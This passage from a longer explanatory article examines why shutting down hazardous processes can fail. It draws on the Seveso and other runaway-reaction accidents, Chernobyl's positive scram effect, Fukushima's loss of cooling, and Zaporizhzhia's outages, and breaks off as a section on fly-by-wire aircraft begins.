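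The question may never be settled. Gustin complains that published accounts contradict each other on basic facts or omit them, including whether the steam valve leaked, and that no precise drawing of the process is available. Fabiano, Reverberi and Lunghi (2017), in *A perspective on Seveso accident based on cause-consequences analysis*, also conclude that the cause remains partly uncertain. The two theories differ on whether stirring alone would have prevented the accident, but the prescribed quench would have prevented it under both. It would have cooled the batch from 158 °C to about 58 °C, and by the usual rule that a reaction's rate at least halves with each 10 °C drop, this would have slowed the reaction at least a thousandfold.

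### How to shut down an exothermic batch

A controlled shutdown makes the mixture safe to leave unattended. The usual order is to stop adding reactants and heat, keep stirring and cooling, dilute or quench the mixture, and only then release the pressure.

| Step | What it achieves | Is it safe to pause here? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the feed and the heating | Adds no more reactants or heat | Only while stirring and cooling continue |
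| Stir and cool | Removes the heat of whatever is still reacting | No |
| Dilute or quench | Slows or ends the reaction | Not halfway, unless tests show that the partly diluted mixture is stable |
| Release the pressure | Leaves the vessel ready to open or empty | Yes, once the mixture is cool and has stopped producing gas |

Stopping the feed works well if the reactants react as soon as they enter, but if they have accumulated, the reaction continues without any feed. At Seveso there was no feed to stop, because the workers had loaded everything at the start.

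ESCIS sets out the limits of each later step. Cooling too hard can freeze a crust onto the wall, which blocks the flow of heat. Hosing the outside of the reactor does little unless the contents are moving. If the stirrer fails, operators can bubble nitrogen through the bottom outlet to mix the liquid, but they should test this on the actual equipment beforehand. A quench needs enough empty space in the vessel, the right proportion of water, and mixing. Some plants instead inject an inhibitor or drop the whole batch into a tank of water below, though emptying a reactor is slower and less reliable than diluting its contents.

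Operators release the pressure last because a hot liquid can boil when the pressure above it falls. It may then foam and carry the reactor's contents out through the vent. If the pressure is already rising dangerously, the operators may have to vent earlier. A vent sized for gas may then be far too small, because foam moves through a pipe at a few metres per second, compared with about 300 for gas.

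Restarting a stirrer that has stopped can also be dangerous, so "keep stirring" does not cover that case. At Hoechst's Griesheim works in Frankfurt in 1993, workers turned off the stirrer to check the liquid level and did not turn it back on. They then added the second reactant for hours, and it collected in a separate layer. Little of it reacted, so the mixture stayed cooler than expected and they heated it. When someone started the stirrer, the layers mixed and reacted all at once, and about ten tonnes escaped through a safety valve. Gustin notes that the plant probably had an alarm for a stirrer that failed but none for one that nobody had started.

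At Mitsui Chemical's Iwakuni-Ohtake works in Japan in 2012, the automatic shutdown worked at first. After trouble with the steam supply, a protective interlock replaced the air in an oxidation reactor with nitrogen and switched to emergency cooling, while stirring continued. About 70 minutes later, the temperature had not dropped, so the staff released the interlock to return to the normal cooling water. Releasing it also stopped the nitrogen and the stirring. The upper part of the liquid had no cooling coil, and peroxide there began to heat itself. The reactor burst, killing one person and injuring 21. Hailwood, who recounts the accident, says the lower part of the liquid was still cooling as the upper part warmed, so a temperature reading from near the bottom would have been falsely reassuring.

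Some chemicals have no safe state at ordinary temperatures. Organic peroxides, which plastics makers use to start reactions, can decompose and catch fire if they get too warm. Arkema's plant in Crosby, Texas, had already stopped production when floods from Hurricane Harvey cut off its main and backup power in August 2017. Workers moved the peroxides from the cold stores into refrigerated trailers, but the flooding disabled the trailers' refrigeration too. The peroxides warmed up and burned over several days. Stopping production had not removed the need for cooling. This was a common-cause failure, because the same flood disabled both the cold stores and the trailers that replaced them.

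### Why shutdowns are hazardous in ordinary plants

Shutdowns can be dangerous even without a runaway reaction. The Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, exploded on 26 April 2018 while workers were shutting down its catalytic cracking unit for planned maintenance. In such a unit, a hot powdered catalyst breaks heavy oil into lighter products in a reactor and collects carbon. The catalyst then passes to a connected vessel, the regenerator, where air burns off the carbon. Because the vessels are connected, operators have to keep the air and flammable vapour apart while the normal flows are stopping.

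That morning, air passed from the regenerator into the reactor and on to equipment containing hydrocarbons. Two vessels exploded, and fragments punctured a tank of hot asphalt, which spilled and ignited about two hours later. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) lists 36 injured workers and about $550 million in property damage. The board's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* says that essential safeguards were missing or ineffective, including a steam barrier in the reactor to hold back the air and valves that close off the catalyst's path between the reactor and regenerator.

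The CSB calls such periods, when a process is not in its normal state, "transient operation". A widely repeated statistic is that they account for half of all process safety incidents. A CSB safety digest cites a 2010 study of refineries for this figure, and Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'* attributes the study to a team led by ExxonMobil. A blog post by the analyst firm LNS Research, *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents*, puts transient operations at a tenth of all operations in its title. If that means a tenth of the time, incidents are nine times as frequent per hour in transient operation as in normal running.

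The 50% figure is weak evidence about shutdowns, though. It combines them with startups and other infrequent work, and LNS Research admits that updated data to confirm it are not readily available. The category can also be very broad. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations* includes runaway reactions, emergency actions by operators and even loss of containment. If a leak counts as an abnormal operation, many accidents fall into the category by definition.

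Other figures differ. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), a conference abstract, puts the share at about 65% without naming a source. The CSB digest also cites the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, as saying that most incidents happen during startup and that incidents are five times more frequent then than in normal operation. If "five times" means per hour, startups would have to take up more than a sixth of a plant's operating time to account for most incidents, yet the digest describes them as a small portion of it. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) found that only three of 38 major incidents investigated by the CSB since 1998 occurred while continuous equipment was starting up, though those three killed 22 people. That count excludes shutdowns and batch processes, so it is not a fair test of the 50% figure.

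There is still good reason to think that an hour of shutdown is more dangerous than an hour of normal running. Chemical Processing points out that people intervene more in these periods, and that operators and written procedures are often the main protection against an accident. At Seveso they were almost the only protection, because the reactor had no automatic control system.

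## Chernobyl, 1986: a shutdown button that raised the power

Unlike the Seveso reactor, Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine had an automatic shutdown system, which operators could also start by hand. At 01:23:40 on 26 April 1986, during a test, an operator pressed the shutdown button, AZ-5, and control rods began to move into the core. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Within about ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart, and the accident spread radioactive material over much of Europe.

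*The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) is usually called INSAG-7, after the advisory group that wrote it. In 1986 the same group had largely accepted the Soviet explanation that the staff were to blame. INSAG-7 shifts much of the blame to the reactor's design. It reprints two Soviet studies from 1991, one by a commission under N. A. Shteynberg and one by a working group under A. A. Abagyan.

### Reactivity, steam and xenon

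When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. If each fission causes on average *k* further fissions, the power holds steady at *k* = 1. Reactivity measures the distance from that balance:

ρ = (*k* − 1)/*k*

Positive reactivity makes the power rise and negative reactivity makes it fall. Control rods lower reactivity by absorbing neutrons.

About half a percent of the neutrons are released seconds or more after fission, when the fission fragments decay. If the reactivity is smaller than this share, the chain reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, so the power rises slowly enough to control. If it is larger, the prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, are enough to make the reaction grow, and the power can multiply many times within a second. Physicists call this threshold one dollar of reactivity.

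Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Slow neutrons split uranium more easily. The water flowed through some 1,660 tubes, and because the graphite did nearly all the slowing, the water's main effect on the chain reaction was to absorb neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer of them and the reactivity rose. This effect is called a positive *void coefficient*, where "voids" are steam bubbles. More power made more steam, which raised the power further.

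The designers had calculated that losing the cooling water would add at most two dollars of reactivity, and that the reactor would shut itself down as the last of the water disappeared. According to Shteynberg's commission, the loss would actually add about five dollars in a core with well-used fuel, and the reactor would not shut itself down at the end.

Xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel, absorbs neutrons very strongly. At steady power, neutrons destroy it about as fast as it forms. After a drop in power, it continues to form from the decay of iodine but fewer neutrons destroy it, so it builds up for hours, which is called *xenon poisoning*. Operators then have to pull out control rods to keep the reactor running.

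### What a control rod did in its first three seconds

The core was 7 m high. Most of its 211 control rods entered from above, and nearly all of these had a graphite rod, the *displacer*, hanging below the section that absorbed neutrons. When a plain absorber leaves the core, water fills its channel and still absorbs some neutrons. The displacer kept that water out, so moving a rod in or out had a larger effect on the chain reaction.

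However, the displacer was only 4.5 m long. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. The tip of the absorber was at the top edge of the core. On a scram, the whole assembly moved down at 0.4 m per second, so it covered the first 1.25 m in about three seconds.

| Depth below the top of the core | Rod fully withdrawn | After about 3 seconds | Local reactivity |
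|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.25 m | water | absorber | falls |
| 1.25–2.5 m | graphite | water | falls |
| 2.5–5.75 m | graphite | graphite | no change |
| 5.75–7 m | water | graphite | rises |

At the bottom of the core, graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons. The absorber needed about 14 seconds to reach this region and 18 seconds for its full travel. The rod moved slowly because it fitted closely in a channel full of water, which damped its motion.

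The net change in reactivity depended on where the neutrons were. If the chain reaction was strong near the top, the absorber could outweigh the effect at the bottom. But in a core this large, distant regions affect each other only weakly. Shteynberg's commission cites calculations that a layer 0.7 to 2 m high, depending on the state of the core, could sustain a chain reaction by itself. Power could therefore rise uncontrollably at the bottom of the core while the top was shutting down. INSAG-7 calls this the *positive scram* effect.

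The designers had not made fast shutdown a priority. RBMK plants supplied a large share of the electricity on their grids, and in the design documents the designers rejected the usual practice of dropping the rods quickly on any emergency signal. In most emergencies, the system was to lower the power in a controlled way and keep the plant running. Like the owners of a gas platform, the designers wanted to avoid the cost of trips, but they accepted a slower shutdown in return.

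### The night of the test

The test was meant to show whether a turbine that had lost its steam could generate enough electricity while still spinning to run cooling pumps during a blackout. Nuclear fuel needs cooling even after a shutdown because it still produces decay heat. Operators began reducing the power early on 25 April, but at 14:00 the grid controller in Kiev asked for a postponement, and the reactor stayed at half power until late evening.

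| Time on 26 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:28 | During a switch between control systems, power falls from about 500 MW to 30 MW |
| 01:03 | Power is back up to 200 MW, but the test plan calls for 700 MW |
| 01:23:04 | Steam valves to the turbine close and the test begins. Four of the eight main pumps start to slow |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses AZ-5 |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal high power and a fast rise. Power passes 530 MW |
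| 01:23:47 | Flow through the other four pumps drops by 40% and steam pressure jumps |
| 01:23:49 | A pressure alarm indicates a burst fuel channel. The rod drives lose power |
| About 01:24 | The control engineer logs severe shocks and notes that the rods have stopped partway |

These figures are for heat output, which was 3,200 MW at full power. At 200 MW, the reactor was running at about 6% of full power.

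By then almost every condition favoured the positive scram. Xenon had built up, and the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to compensate. The middle of the core held more xenon than the ends, so power peaked near both the top and the bottom, and the two halves were running almost independently. The water entered the core only about 3 °C below its boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam in the lower part of the core. An RBMK starts its life with roughly 240 extra absorbers, but only one was still in place in this reactor.

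At 0.4 m per second, the rods would have moved about 3.6 m down in nine seconds, roughly halfway. This agrees with the commission's conclusion that they jammed there when bursting fuel channels lifted the structure above the core. With all its rods in, the reactor would have been safe as far as the chain reaction was concerned, but inserting them took it through a dangerous state first.

### The number that nobody could see

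The *operating reactivity margin* is the amount of control rod still in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. The procedures called for a margin of 26 to 30 at full power and for immediate shutdown if it fell to 15. After the accident, researchers calculated what a scram would do at different margins, and Shteynberg's commission summarises their work.

| Margin | Effect of a scram |
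|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Strongly reduces reactivity |
| About 15 rods | Takes away less than one dollar in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Adds reactivity for the first eight seconds |

Calculations after the accident put the margin just before the test at six to eight rods. Fuel channels were bursting nine seconds after the operator pressed the button, so a shutdown that took effect only after eight seconds was too slow to prevent this.

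The operators had no practical way to track this margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 m from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through its measurements, and no alarm or automatic trip depended on the result. The operators probably knew that the margin was shrinking, but the procedures treated it as a means of keeping the power evenly spread, and nobody had told them that it also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work.

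An operator who noticed that the margin was far too low and shut the reactor down, as the rule required, would therefore have set off the effect. The commission thought that using the emergency system at any time from about 00:30 would have damaged the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. It also found that the staff had broken the rule by running the reactor for hours after the margin had fallen to 13.2 rods on the morning of 25 April.

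A correct margin would not have been sufficient either, because very different arrangements of rods can give the same margin. The IAEA's advisers point out that the absorbing tips need to be where a small movement has a large effect, which is never the case at the edge of the core.

### The warning from Ignalina

Physicists had measured the positive scram effect in late 1983, more than two years before the accident, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and also at Chernobyl's Unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute, the scientific manager of the RBMK programme, warned in writing that a scram could add reactivity after an ordinary event such as the loss of one turbine, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

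In 1984 the chief design organisation told all plants with RBMK reactors that it intended to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 and to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. It never imposed the restriction. INSAG-7 reports a widespread view that the conditions for the effect would never arise, and adds that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The restriction might not have been enough anyway, because the commission estimated that it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. In 1977 the chief design engineer had proposed a better remedy, which was for a scram to also push the short rods into the core from below, but most units, including Unit 4, never adopted it.

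Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who drew up the test programme and was in the control room that night, wrote in the trade magazine NEI in 1995 that operators had also seen high-power alarms just after some earlier scrams. They could not explain the alarms, so they dismissed them as false. Dyatlov believed the power had really surged.

The Soviet delegation did not mention the effect when it explained the accident to the IAEA in August 1986. Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest it publicly, because some could not reproduce the power surge with steam alone. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

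### Did the scram start the surge?

The power may already have been climbing when the operator pressed the button. As the four pumps slowed, less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the positive void coefficient raised the reactivity. INSAG-7 calls this "at least in part the cause of the accident".

The recorded data do not fit well with a surge before the scram. Total flow fell by only 10 to 15% in 35 seconds, and two sets of calculations, one Soviet and one American, found that the control rods could offset the small amount of reactivity this added. Shteynberg's commission found no increase in power and nothing else that required anyone to act before 01:23:40. It could not establish why the operator pressed the button. Dyatlov said the work was finished and the staff wanted to shut the reactor down. He insisted that they did so calmly, and that the result would have been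 the same if they had cancelled the test at the last moment. He had gone to prison for the accident and had a strong interest in saying so, but the commission based its finding on the instruments.

It is less clear that the rods alone added enough reactivity to destroy the core. Abagyan's group compared three computer models. In all of them, the reactivity of the whole core dipped for about a second, then rose as the power shifted to the bottom, but the peak power ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level. The institute that had designed the reactor produced the lowest figure, about 700 MW, which is less than a quarter of the reactor's normal full power. It argued that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps or boiling at the core inlet. The commission replied that nobody had produced evidence of this in four years, and that the results depended heavily on uncertain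 starting conditions. In one calculation, varying the initial power distribution by 20% changed the total power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level.

None of the three models reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Dyatlov objected that the clock recorded only whole seconds, so the real interval could have been almost four. One of the models did show a steep rise by then.

Later simulations support the rod effect but do not settle how large it was. Mercier and co-authors (2021) modelled a small block of seven fuel channels and two control channels. With xenon in the upper half, the first movement of the rods raised the multiplication factor by 0.00396, or roughly 70 cents. Without xenon, the same movement lowered it by 0.00344. The increase is probably too large for the real reactor, because the block has more than twice as many control channels per fuel channel. They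 also assume that the operators were reacting to a rise in power, which the commission did not find. In *Model of Reactivity Accident of the RBMK-1000 Reactor*, Borysenko and Goranchuk (2022) varied the strength and speed of the rods together with the effects of fuel temperature and water density. They report that their model matched the recorded data best when it included steam production in the core.

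Most likely, the control rods started the surge and steam made it destructive. The low power probably made the surge worse. Mercier and Borysenko (2023) show that if the control rods do not intervene, adding the same reactivity to an RBMK leads to a higher final power when the reactor starts at a lower power. Dyatlov, who had chosen to go ahead at 200 MW, maintained that this reactor could also have exploded at 700 MW.

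The IAEA's advisers were more cautious, calling the scram "probably a decisive contributory factor" and saying that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. They thought the exact cause did not really matter, because a flaw that could have destroyed the reactor was unacceptable whether or not it had done so that night. They still judged the operators harshly for changing the test plan on the spot, and noted that rods withdrawn so far would have been slow to act even with a sound design. Dyatlov asked how the staff could have compensated for design errors that nobody had told them about.

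### The repairs

The quickest repair was to change where the rods rested. A new upper stop, one of the measures announced within six weeks of the accident, kept them 1.2 m inside the core. In that position, each rod's displacer already reached almost to the bottom of the core, so it had hardly any water left to push out.

Engineers then replaced the rods with a type that had a longer absorber and left no water column at the bottom of the channel. New drives cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12. Engineers also added a separate system of 24 fast rods, which move through gas in channels cooled by only a thin film of water. In tests, the fast rods removed more than two dollars of reactivity in less than 2.5 seconds.

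Other changes made the reactor less sensitive to steam. Operators installed 80 to 90 fixed absorbers in each core and began switching to more highly enriched fuel to compensate. The absorbers and a higher operating margin cut the reactivity added by losing the cooling water from about five dollars to about one. The margin below which the reactor must shut down doubled to 30 rods, and the control panel now shows the margin.

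INSAG-7 states that safety rods protect against a power surge only if they reduce reactivity significantly as soon as they enter the core. Soviet regulations from 1974 also required a system that could stop the chain reaction under any normal or accident conditions, even with one of the most effective rods stuck. Applied to any machine with a stop button, these requirements mean that the stop must reduce the hazard from its first movement, in every state the system can reach. A successful test in one state is not enough, because rods that would have shut the reactor down at a margin of 30 increased its power at 7.

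## Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia: reactors that need power after they are shut down

On 11 March 2011, a large earthquake triggered the emergency shutdown of three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The control rods stopped the chain reactions, which they had failed to do at Chernobyl. But the fuel kept producing heat, a tsunami cut off the electricity for the cooling systems, and within days the fuel in all three reactors had melted. The six reactors at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine have been shut down for about four years and still need electricity for cooling.

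### Decay heat

When a uranium nucleus splits, it leaves smaller nuclei, many of them radioactive. These keep decaying and releasing heat after the chain reaction stops, and operators cannot stop the decay. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) puts decay heat at 6–7% of full power just after a shutdown and below 1% within a day. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat, 1% is still 30 MW.

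A common approximation carries the names of the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner:

*P*(*t*)/*P*₀ = 0.066 · [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)]

Here *P*₀ is the power before shutdown, *T* is how long the reactor had been running at that power, and *t* is the time since shutdown, with both times in seconds. The first term shrinks slowly, halving each time *t* grows 32-fold. The second term accounts for how long the reactor had been running, since fuel that has run for only a few weeks contains fewer long-lived decay products.

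Take Fukushima's Unit 1, with a full power of 1,380 MW of heat, and suppose it had run steadily for a year. One hour after the shutdown, the formula gives

0.066 × (0.1944 − 0.0316) = 0.0107

or 1.07% of full power, which is 14.8 MW. Turning a kilogram of boiling water into steam at atmospheric pressure takes 2.26 megajoules, so this heat boils away 6.5 kg of water a second, or about 24 tonnes an hour.

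| Time since shutdown | Share of full power | Heat | Water boiled away per hour | Time to boil away 100 tonnes at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.7% | 37 MW | 59 tonnes | 1.7 hours |
| 1 hour | 1.07% | 14.8 MW | 24 tonnes | 4.2 hours |
| 1 day | 0.47% | 6.5 MW | 10 tonnes | 10 hours |
| 30 days | 0.14% | 1.9 MW | 3 tonnes | 33 hours |

The formula is rough. A common rule of thumb puts decay heat at 1.5% one hour after shutdown, so the formula's early values may be too low. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* says that such formulas suit the first few days but later overestimate the heat by up to a factor of two. It also says that the papers usually cited for the Way–Wigner formula do not seem to contain it. The formula works reasonably well for the first day at Fukushima. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 Accident Timeline*,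 about 18 and a half hours after shutdown the reactor needed 56 US gallons of water a minute (12.7 tonnes an hour) to keep up with decay heat. The formula gives 11 tonnes an hour.

### Fifty-one minutes with power

The earthquake damaged switchgear and brought down a transmission tower, so the plant lost its grid connection at about the time the reactors shut down. Emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, and the loss of the grid alone did no harm. The table is based on the IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events*. The isolation condensers in the table were the reactor's first means of cooling after the shutdown.

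| Time | Event at Unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 11 March, 14:46 | The earthquake strikes. The reactor shuts down and the plant loses grid power |
| 14:47 | Diesel generators start |
| 14:52 | Both isolation condensers start automatically |
| 15:03 | Operators stop both condensers because the reactor is cooling too fast |
| 15:17–15:34 | Operators run one condenser three times, for two minutes each, and stop it again |
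| 15:36 | A tsunami wave 14–15 m high reaches the plant |
| 15:37 | The diesel generators stop. Battery power fails over the next few minutes |
| 18:18 | Some indicator lamps work again. Operators open two condenser valves and see steam for a short time |
| 20:50 | A diesel fire pump is running, but cannot push water into the reactor |
| 21:51 | High radiation turns workers back from the reactor building |
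| 12 March, 05:46 | A fire engine begins shuttling fresh water to the reactor |
| 15:36 | Hydrogen, which forms when very hot fuel cladding reacts with steam, explodes in the reactor building |

The flood caused a large common-cause failure. It reached diesel generators, switchboards, pumps and batteries, and five of the plant's six units lost AC power within five minutes. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood above the water. Workers later ran a cable from it to Unit 5, whose core also contained fuel, and neither reactor melted down.

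Unit 1's fire pump delivered no water because the pressure in the reactor was about 6.9 megapascals and the pump could manage only 0.79. Lowering the pressure meant opening relief valves, which needed batteries. Control room operators asked the plant's emergency centre for batteries, but staff there did not act on the request for several hours, possibly because they believed the isolation condenser was still cooling the reactor. When the fire engine started pumping the next morning, it delivered water only about an eighth as fast as the decay heat was boiling it away.

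### Condenser valves that closed on a loss of power

An isolation condenser is a tank of water outside the containment, the strong enclosure around the reactor. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes inside the tank, condenses and runs back down as water. The water in the tank boils and escapes as clean steam. The circuit needs no pump, which ought to make it ideal for a blackout.

Each condenser had four valves, two on the steam pipe and two on the return pipe. One valve of each pair was inside the containment and the other was outside. If one of the pipes broke, radioactive steam could escape from the reactor, so a protective circuit signaled all four valves to close when it detected a break. The circuit ran on DC power and sent the same signal when that power failed.

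So the control logic was de-energize-to-trip, like the circuit for the gas valve on an offshore platform, but the valves had electric motors instead of springs and took 20 to 30 seconds to close. The outer valves used DC power and the inner ones AC. A valve stayed where it was if its motor lost power before the protective circuit did. If the circuit lost power first, the motor still had power when the order to close arrived.

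The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) concludes that the circuit probably failed first and that the inner valves closed most of the way. Operators could not reach those valves, and could not reopen them remotely without AC power. The valves' exact position will stay uncertain until someone can enter the containment to inspect them.

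The control logic, which the council blames for the loss of cooling, is only part of the explanation. Operators had stopped the condenser at 15:34, three minutes before the blackout, by closing the outer return valve. Their procedures limited cooling to 55 °C an hour, and they expected to reopen the valve a few minutes later, but they couldn't do so without power. The protective circuit then made cooling much harder to restore by closing valves that the operators had left open. When some battery power returned at 18:18, they opened both outer valves, but the inner ones probably let little steam through. If the inner valves had been fully open, this might have restored cooling, though perhaps too late, because staff had calculated at 17:15 that the water would drop below the top of the fuel within an hour.

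According to a comment in the American Nuclear Society's timeline, however, the condenser probably worked at least partially before 18:18, because otherwise the core would already have been uncovered. The radiation in the building that evening suggests that any such cooling was far from enough.

The operators could not see this happening because the blackout had disabled the valve indicators as well as the valves, and for a time they assumed the condenser was working. At 22:00 a gauge running on temporary batteries showed the water 550 mm above the fuel, a reading that was almost certainly wrong. The site superintendent and the emergency centre did not fully understand that the condenser had stopped until 23:50, about eight hours after the blackout.

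The valves were fail-safe against a broken pipe because closing them would have kept the steam in, but in a blackout with intact pipes they needed to be open. No fixed position suits both cases, and the circuit could not distinguish a blackout from a break once it had lost power.

### Units 2 and 3

Unit 2 had a different cooling system, in which steam from the reactor drove a turbine that powered a pump. Its valves were designed to stay in position when power failed. Operators had started the system at 15:39, about two minutes before they lost AC power, so the valves stayed open and the pump ran for almost three days, although nobody could control it. If the power had failed a few minutes earlier, the same design would have left the pump off. At first the site superintendent thought Unit 2 was in more trouble than Unit 1.

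The pump at Unit 2 ran for nearly three days before it stopped at about 13:30 on 14 March, but workers had not managed to get a replacement running in that time. A hydrogen explosion at Unit 3 had already destroyed a fire engine and hoses and forced workers to leave. The water level in Unit 2 fell for hours. That evening, operators released the pressure so that fire engines could add water, but much of the remaining water escaped as steam, leaving the core uncovered.

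Unit 3 still had battery power, so its operators could control the cooling. In the early hours of 13 March they worried that a steam-driven pump might break down, so they turned it off and planned to use the fire pump instead. But the relief valves did not open, the pressure stayed too high for the fire pump, and the steam-driven pump would not restart, probably because the batteries had run down. The National Research Council estimates that the operators had less than two hours after stopping the pump before core damage would begin, and the reactor went without cooling for more than six. The council criticises them for stopping one source of water before the next was ready, although it doubts that the fire pump could have cooled the reactor adequately even if the valves had opened.

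### Passive cooling and its limits

An obvious response to an accident caused by lost electricity is to build reactors that cool themselves without it. This passive cooling relies on gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot water to rise. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, uses natural circulation to carry decay heat from the core to a large tank inside the containment. Water from another tank on the roof runs down the outside of the steel containment vessel and carries the heat away. The designers intended this to work for 72 hours without electricity or action by staff.

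That figure is a grace period, after which someone has to refill the roof tank. Refilling it is much easier than running large pumps from the first hour, but it still requires water, equipment and a passable road.

The isolation condenser at Unit 1 was itself a passive system. Natural circulation needs no power once it has started, but steam cannot flow past a closed valve. Designers can reduce this risk with valves that open when power fails, although a valve that opens too readily may cause trouble in normal operation. The condenser also worked so well at first that operators kept turning it off to prevent the reactor from cooling too quickly. Staff also need some way to check that a passive system is working. At Unit 1 they listened for steam and looked for a plume above the building.

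### Cold shutdown and the time it gives

A reactor can also become safer with time. In hot shutdown, the chain reaction has stopped but the water in the reactor is still hot and usually under pressure. USC's *Cold shutdown reduces risk of disaster at Ukraine nuclear plant* gives the US regulator's definition of cold shutdown, in which the coolant is below 93 °C and at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure a fire pump can add water directly, which Unit 1's fire pump could not do. Water in a reactor in cold shutdown also has to warm up before it boils.

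Nuclear fuel still produces heat when a reactor is in cold shutdown. Arms Control Wonk's *ZNPP Risk* cites a risk assessment in which the ordinary heat-removal system could easily handle a burst pipe in that state, but adds that specialists in Zaporizhzhia's reactor type do not think cold shutdown rules out a severe accident.

The biggest change is in the process safety time, the time between losing all cooling and damaging the fuel. Dmytro Humenyuk, a Ukrainian nuclear safety analyst, told Espreso that after a total loss of power, fuel at Zaporizhzhia would start to melt in about three hours if the reactor had been running, and in a few days if it was in cold shutdown. The estimates have grown as the fuel has aged. In *European nuclear regulators warn of escalating accident risks in Ukraine this winter*, Gorchakov (2025) expected evaporating water in the reactor buildings to cool the fuel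 for at least two to three weeks. *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026), from the Dutch nuclear regulator ANVS, gives about three weeks. The estimates are not fully comparable, because ANVS describes fuel in storage pools and Humenyuk describes fuel in a reactor.

The heat figures make the longer times plausible. Gorchakov puts decay heat at no more than 0.8 MW per reactor, or 2.5 MW per unit including the spent fuel in its pool. That is enough to boil away 4 tonnes of water an hour. An expert whom RBC-Ukraine interviewed estimated about 1 MW per unit, half from the reactor and half from the pool, which would boil away only 1.6 tonnes an hour.

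### Zaporizhzhia without a grid connection

Zaporizhzhia is Europe's largest nuclear plant, with an electrical capacity of 5,700 MW. Russian forces have held it since March 2022, and all six reactors are now in cold shutdown. The plant had ten external power lines before the war. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that it had one working line left by August 2026 and had lost all external power 25 times, 13 of them in the preceding four months. No outage had interrupted reactor cooling or released radioactive material.

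On 20 August 2026 that line failed again after military activity, and the diesel generators started automatically. The plant's last diesel delivery had come in March, and fighting had held up the one planned for May. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) quotes the IAEA's warning, at the end of August, that the plant could face a station blackout within about ten days unless it received more diesel or regained its grid connection. ANVS's three weeks would have begun only once the blackout started, so any accident was still about a month away.

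Technicians repaired the line on 7 September, after 18 days, under a local ceasefire that the IAEA had arranged. The whole site was then using 11 MW, about 0.2% of what it could once generate, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

Staff had also been preparing for a blackout by adding water to all six spent-fuel pools. Nuclear Engineering International explains that the extra water gives them more time before the pools boil if the diesel runs out. If a pool receives 0.5 MW of heat, an extra 50 tonnes of water at 30 °C would take about eight hours to reach boiling point and another 2.6 days to boil away. The extra water is cheap and needs no power once it is in the pool, but workers had to watch for leaks at the higher level.

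Zaporizhzhia lost external power for the 28th time on 25 November. Four generators started, but staff soon shut down two to save diesel and turned off the site's heating in freezing weather. They also switched off every reactor's heat-removal pumps and kept only the pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that temperatures were still within normal limits but rising, so staff would have to restart pumps from time to time. The operators at Fukushima's Unit 1 had also paused cooling on purpose, but they did so less than an hour after the shutdown, when they had only a few hours to restart it. If a pump failed to restart at Zaporizhzhia, staff would have days or weeks to make repairs.

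With these savings, the plant estimated that it had enough diesel for more than ten days. On 1 December it reported receiving another 100 tonnes, reportedly the first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026). In August, however, IAEA staff had seen several dozen tonnes brought in from nearby stores. Crews repaired the line during another ceasefire, and the plant reconnected to the grid at 20:22 on 5 December, eleven days after losing its connection, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026).

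The Zaporizhzhia plant has 19 emergency generators, far more than it needs, so the failure of a few would hardly matter. But they all need diesel, and the fighting that cuts the power line also blocks fuel deliveries and keeps repair crews away. More generators would not solve these problems. The IAEA is instead pressing both sides to allow repairs to the main 750-kilovolt line, so that the plant no longer depends on a single connection.

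## Fly-by-wire aircraft: control that must continue after a fault

If a cooling pump at Zaporizhzhia fails to restart, staff have days to repair it. An airliner cannot safely go without its flight controls for more than a few seconds, so a backup must take over automatically.

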